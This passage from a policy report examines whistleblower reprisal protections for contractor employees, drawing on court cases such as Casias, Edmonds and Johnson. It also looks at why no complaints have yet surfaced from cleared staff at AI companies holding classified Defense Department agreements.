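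She could still have a claim against her own company if it then dismissed or demoted her. The statute's exception for official directives covers only instructions from government officials, so Palantir's request would not excuse a reprisal. The company might argue that it acted only to keep an important partner and did not know about her disclosure. Sending her report to her own company's compliance officer, as well as to anyone at Palantir, would help her show that her company knew.

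S. 874, the Senate bill on contractor whistleblowers, would replace "employee" with the broader term "protected individual" (congress.wiki, 2025). This could help people with unusual working arrangements, but the change alone would not determine which company they can sue.

### Results in court

A contractor employee can win, as the Raytheon test manager Bruce Casias did, but his victory on appeal came more than six years after his report.

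Floret Ikome went even longer without a ruling on his reprisal claim. His dispute with CSRA, the Environmental Protection Agency contractor that had employed him, began in 2017, HCAMag reported, and he lost his case against the agency's inspector general in May 2026.

Secrecy and clearance rules have also limited what courts can review in cleared workers' lawsuits. Sibel Edmonds, the FBI contract linguist, and Dana Johnson, the Raytheon engineer, both used official channels. The state secrets privilege ended Edmonds's lawsuit about two years after she lost her contract. In Johnson's case, the appeals court could not examine whether his dismissal was a pretext because he had lost his clearance.

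These two cases are too few to estimate how often cleared employees lose. But Casias was able to put Raytheon's explanation for his demotion before a jury, and neither Edmonds nor Johnson reached one. A cleared engineer with evidence as good as Casias's could lose because a court will not examine it.

### Missing cases and AI companies

None of the contractors named in these complaints and lawsuits is an AI company with one of the 2025 and 2026 classified agreements, and none of the known cases involves a cleared employee of an AI company. This is weak evidence that no such employee has complained, because the semiannual reports name a contractor only after the inspector general confirms reprisal. A pending, rejected or settled complaint against OpenAI or Google would not appear in them.

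It may also be too early for a published report. The Defense Department's first direct agreements with these companies date from summer 2025. If an engineer complained that August and her case moved as slowly as Goldbelt's appears to have, the inspector general would publish a report around December 2027.

Fewer investigations may add to the delay. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that cabinet departments' inspectors general issued 25 percent fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than they did on average from 2020 to 2024. That half-year included a 43-day government shutdown.

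Intelligence cases are even harder to count. Section 4701 excludes many of them, and the government can withhold the details of the rest. The Black Vault's *DoD IG Releases Final UAP Whistleblower Reprisal Report* describes a complaint that officials revoked someone's clearance and denied them access to compartmented programs. The complainant had reported to the inspector general about unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's term for UFOs. The released summary redacts the names of the complainant and the agency. The website's founder had requested such records under the Freedom of Information Act, and DoD OIG (2026) took eight months to answer.

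Some concerns never become complaints. GAO's *Whistleblowers* (2024) reports that officials at three bodies that oversaw pandemic spending knew of no disclosures or retaliation complaints from contractors' or grantees' staff. Workers may have had nothing to report, or they may have gone to other offices or kept quiet. A cleared AI researcher can also ask to leave the classified project and return to commercial work. Her company would have to tell the government why she wanted to withdraw, but no inspector general would count her case unless she alleged reprisal.
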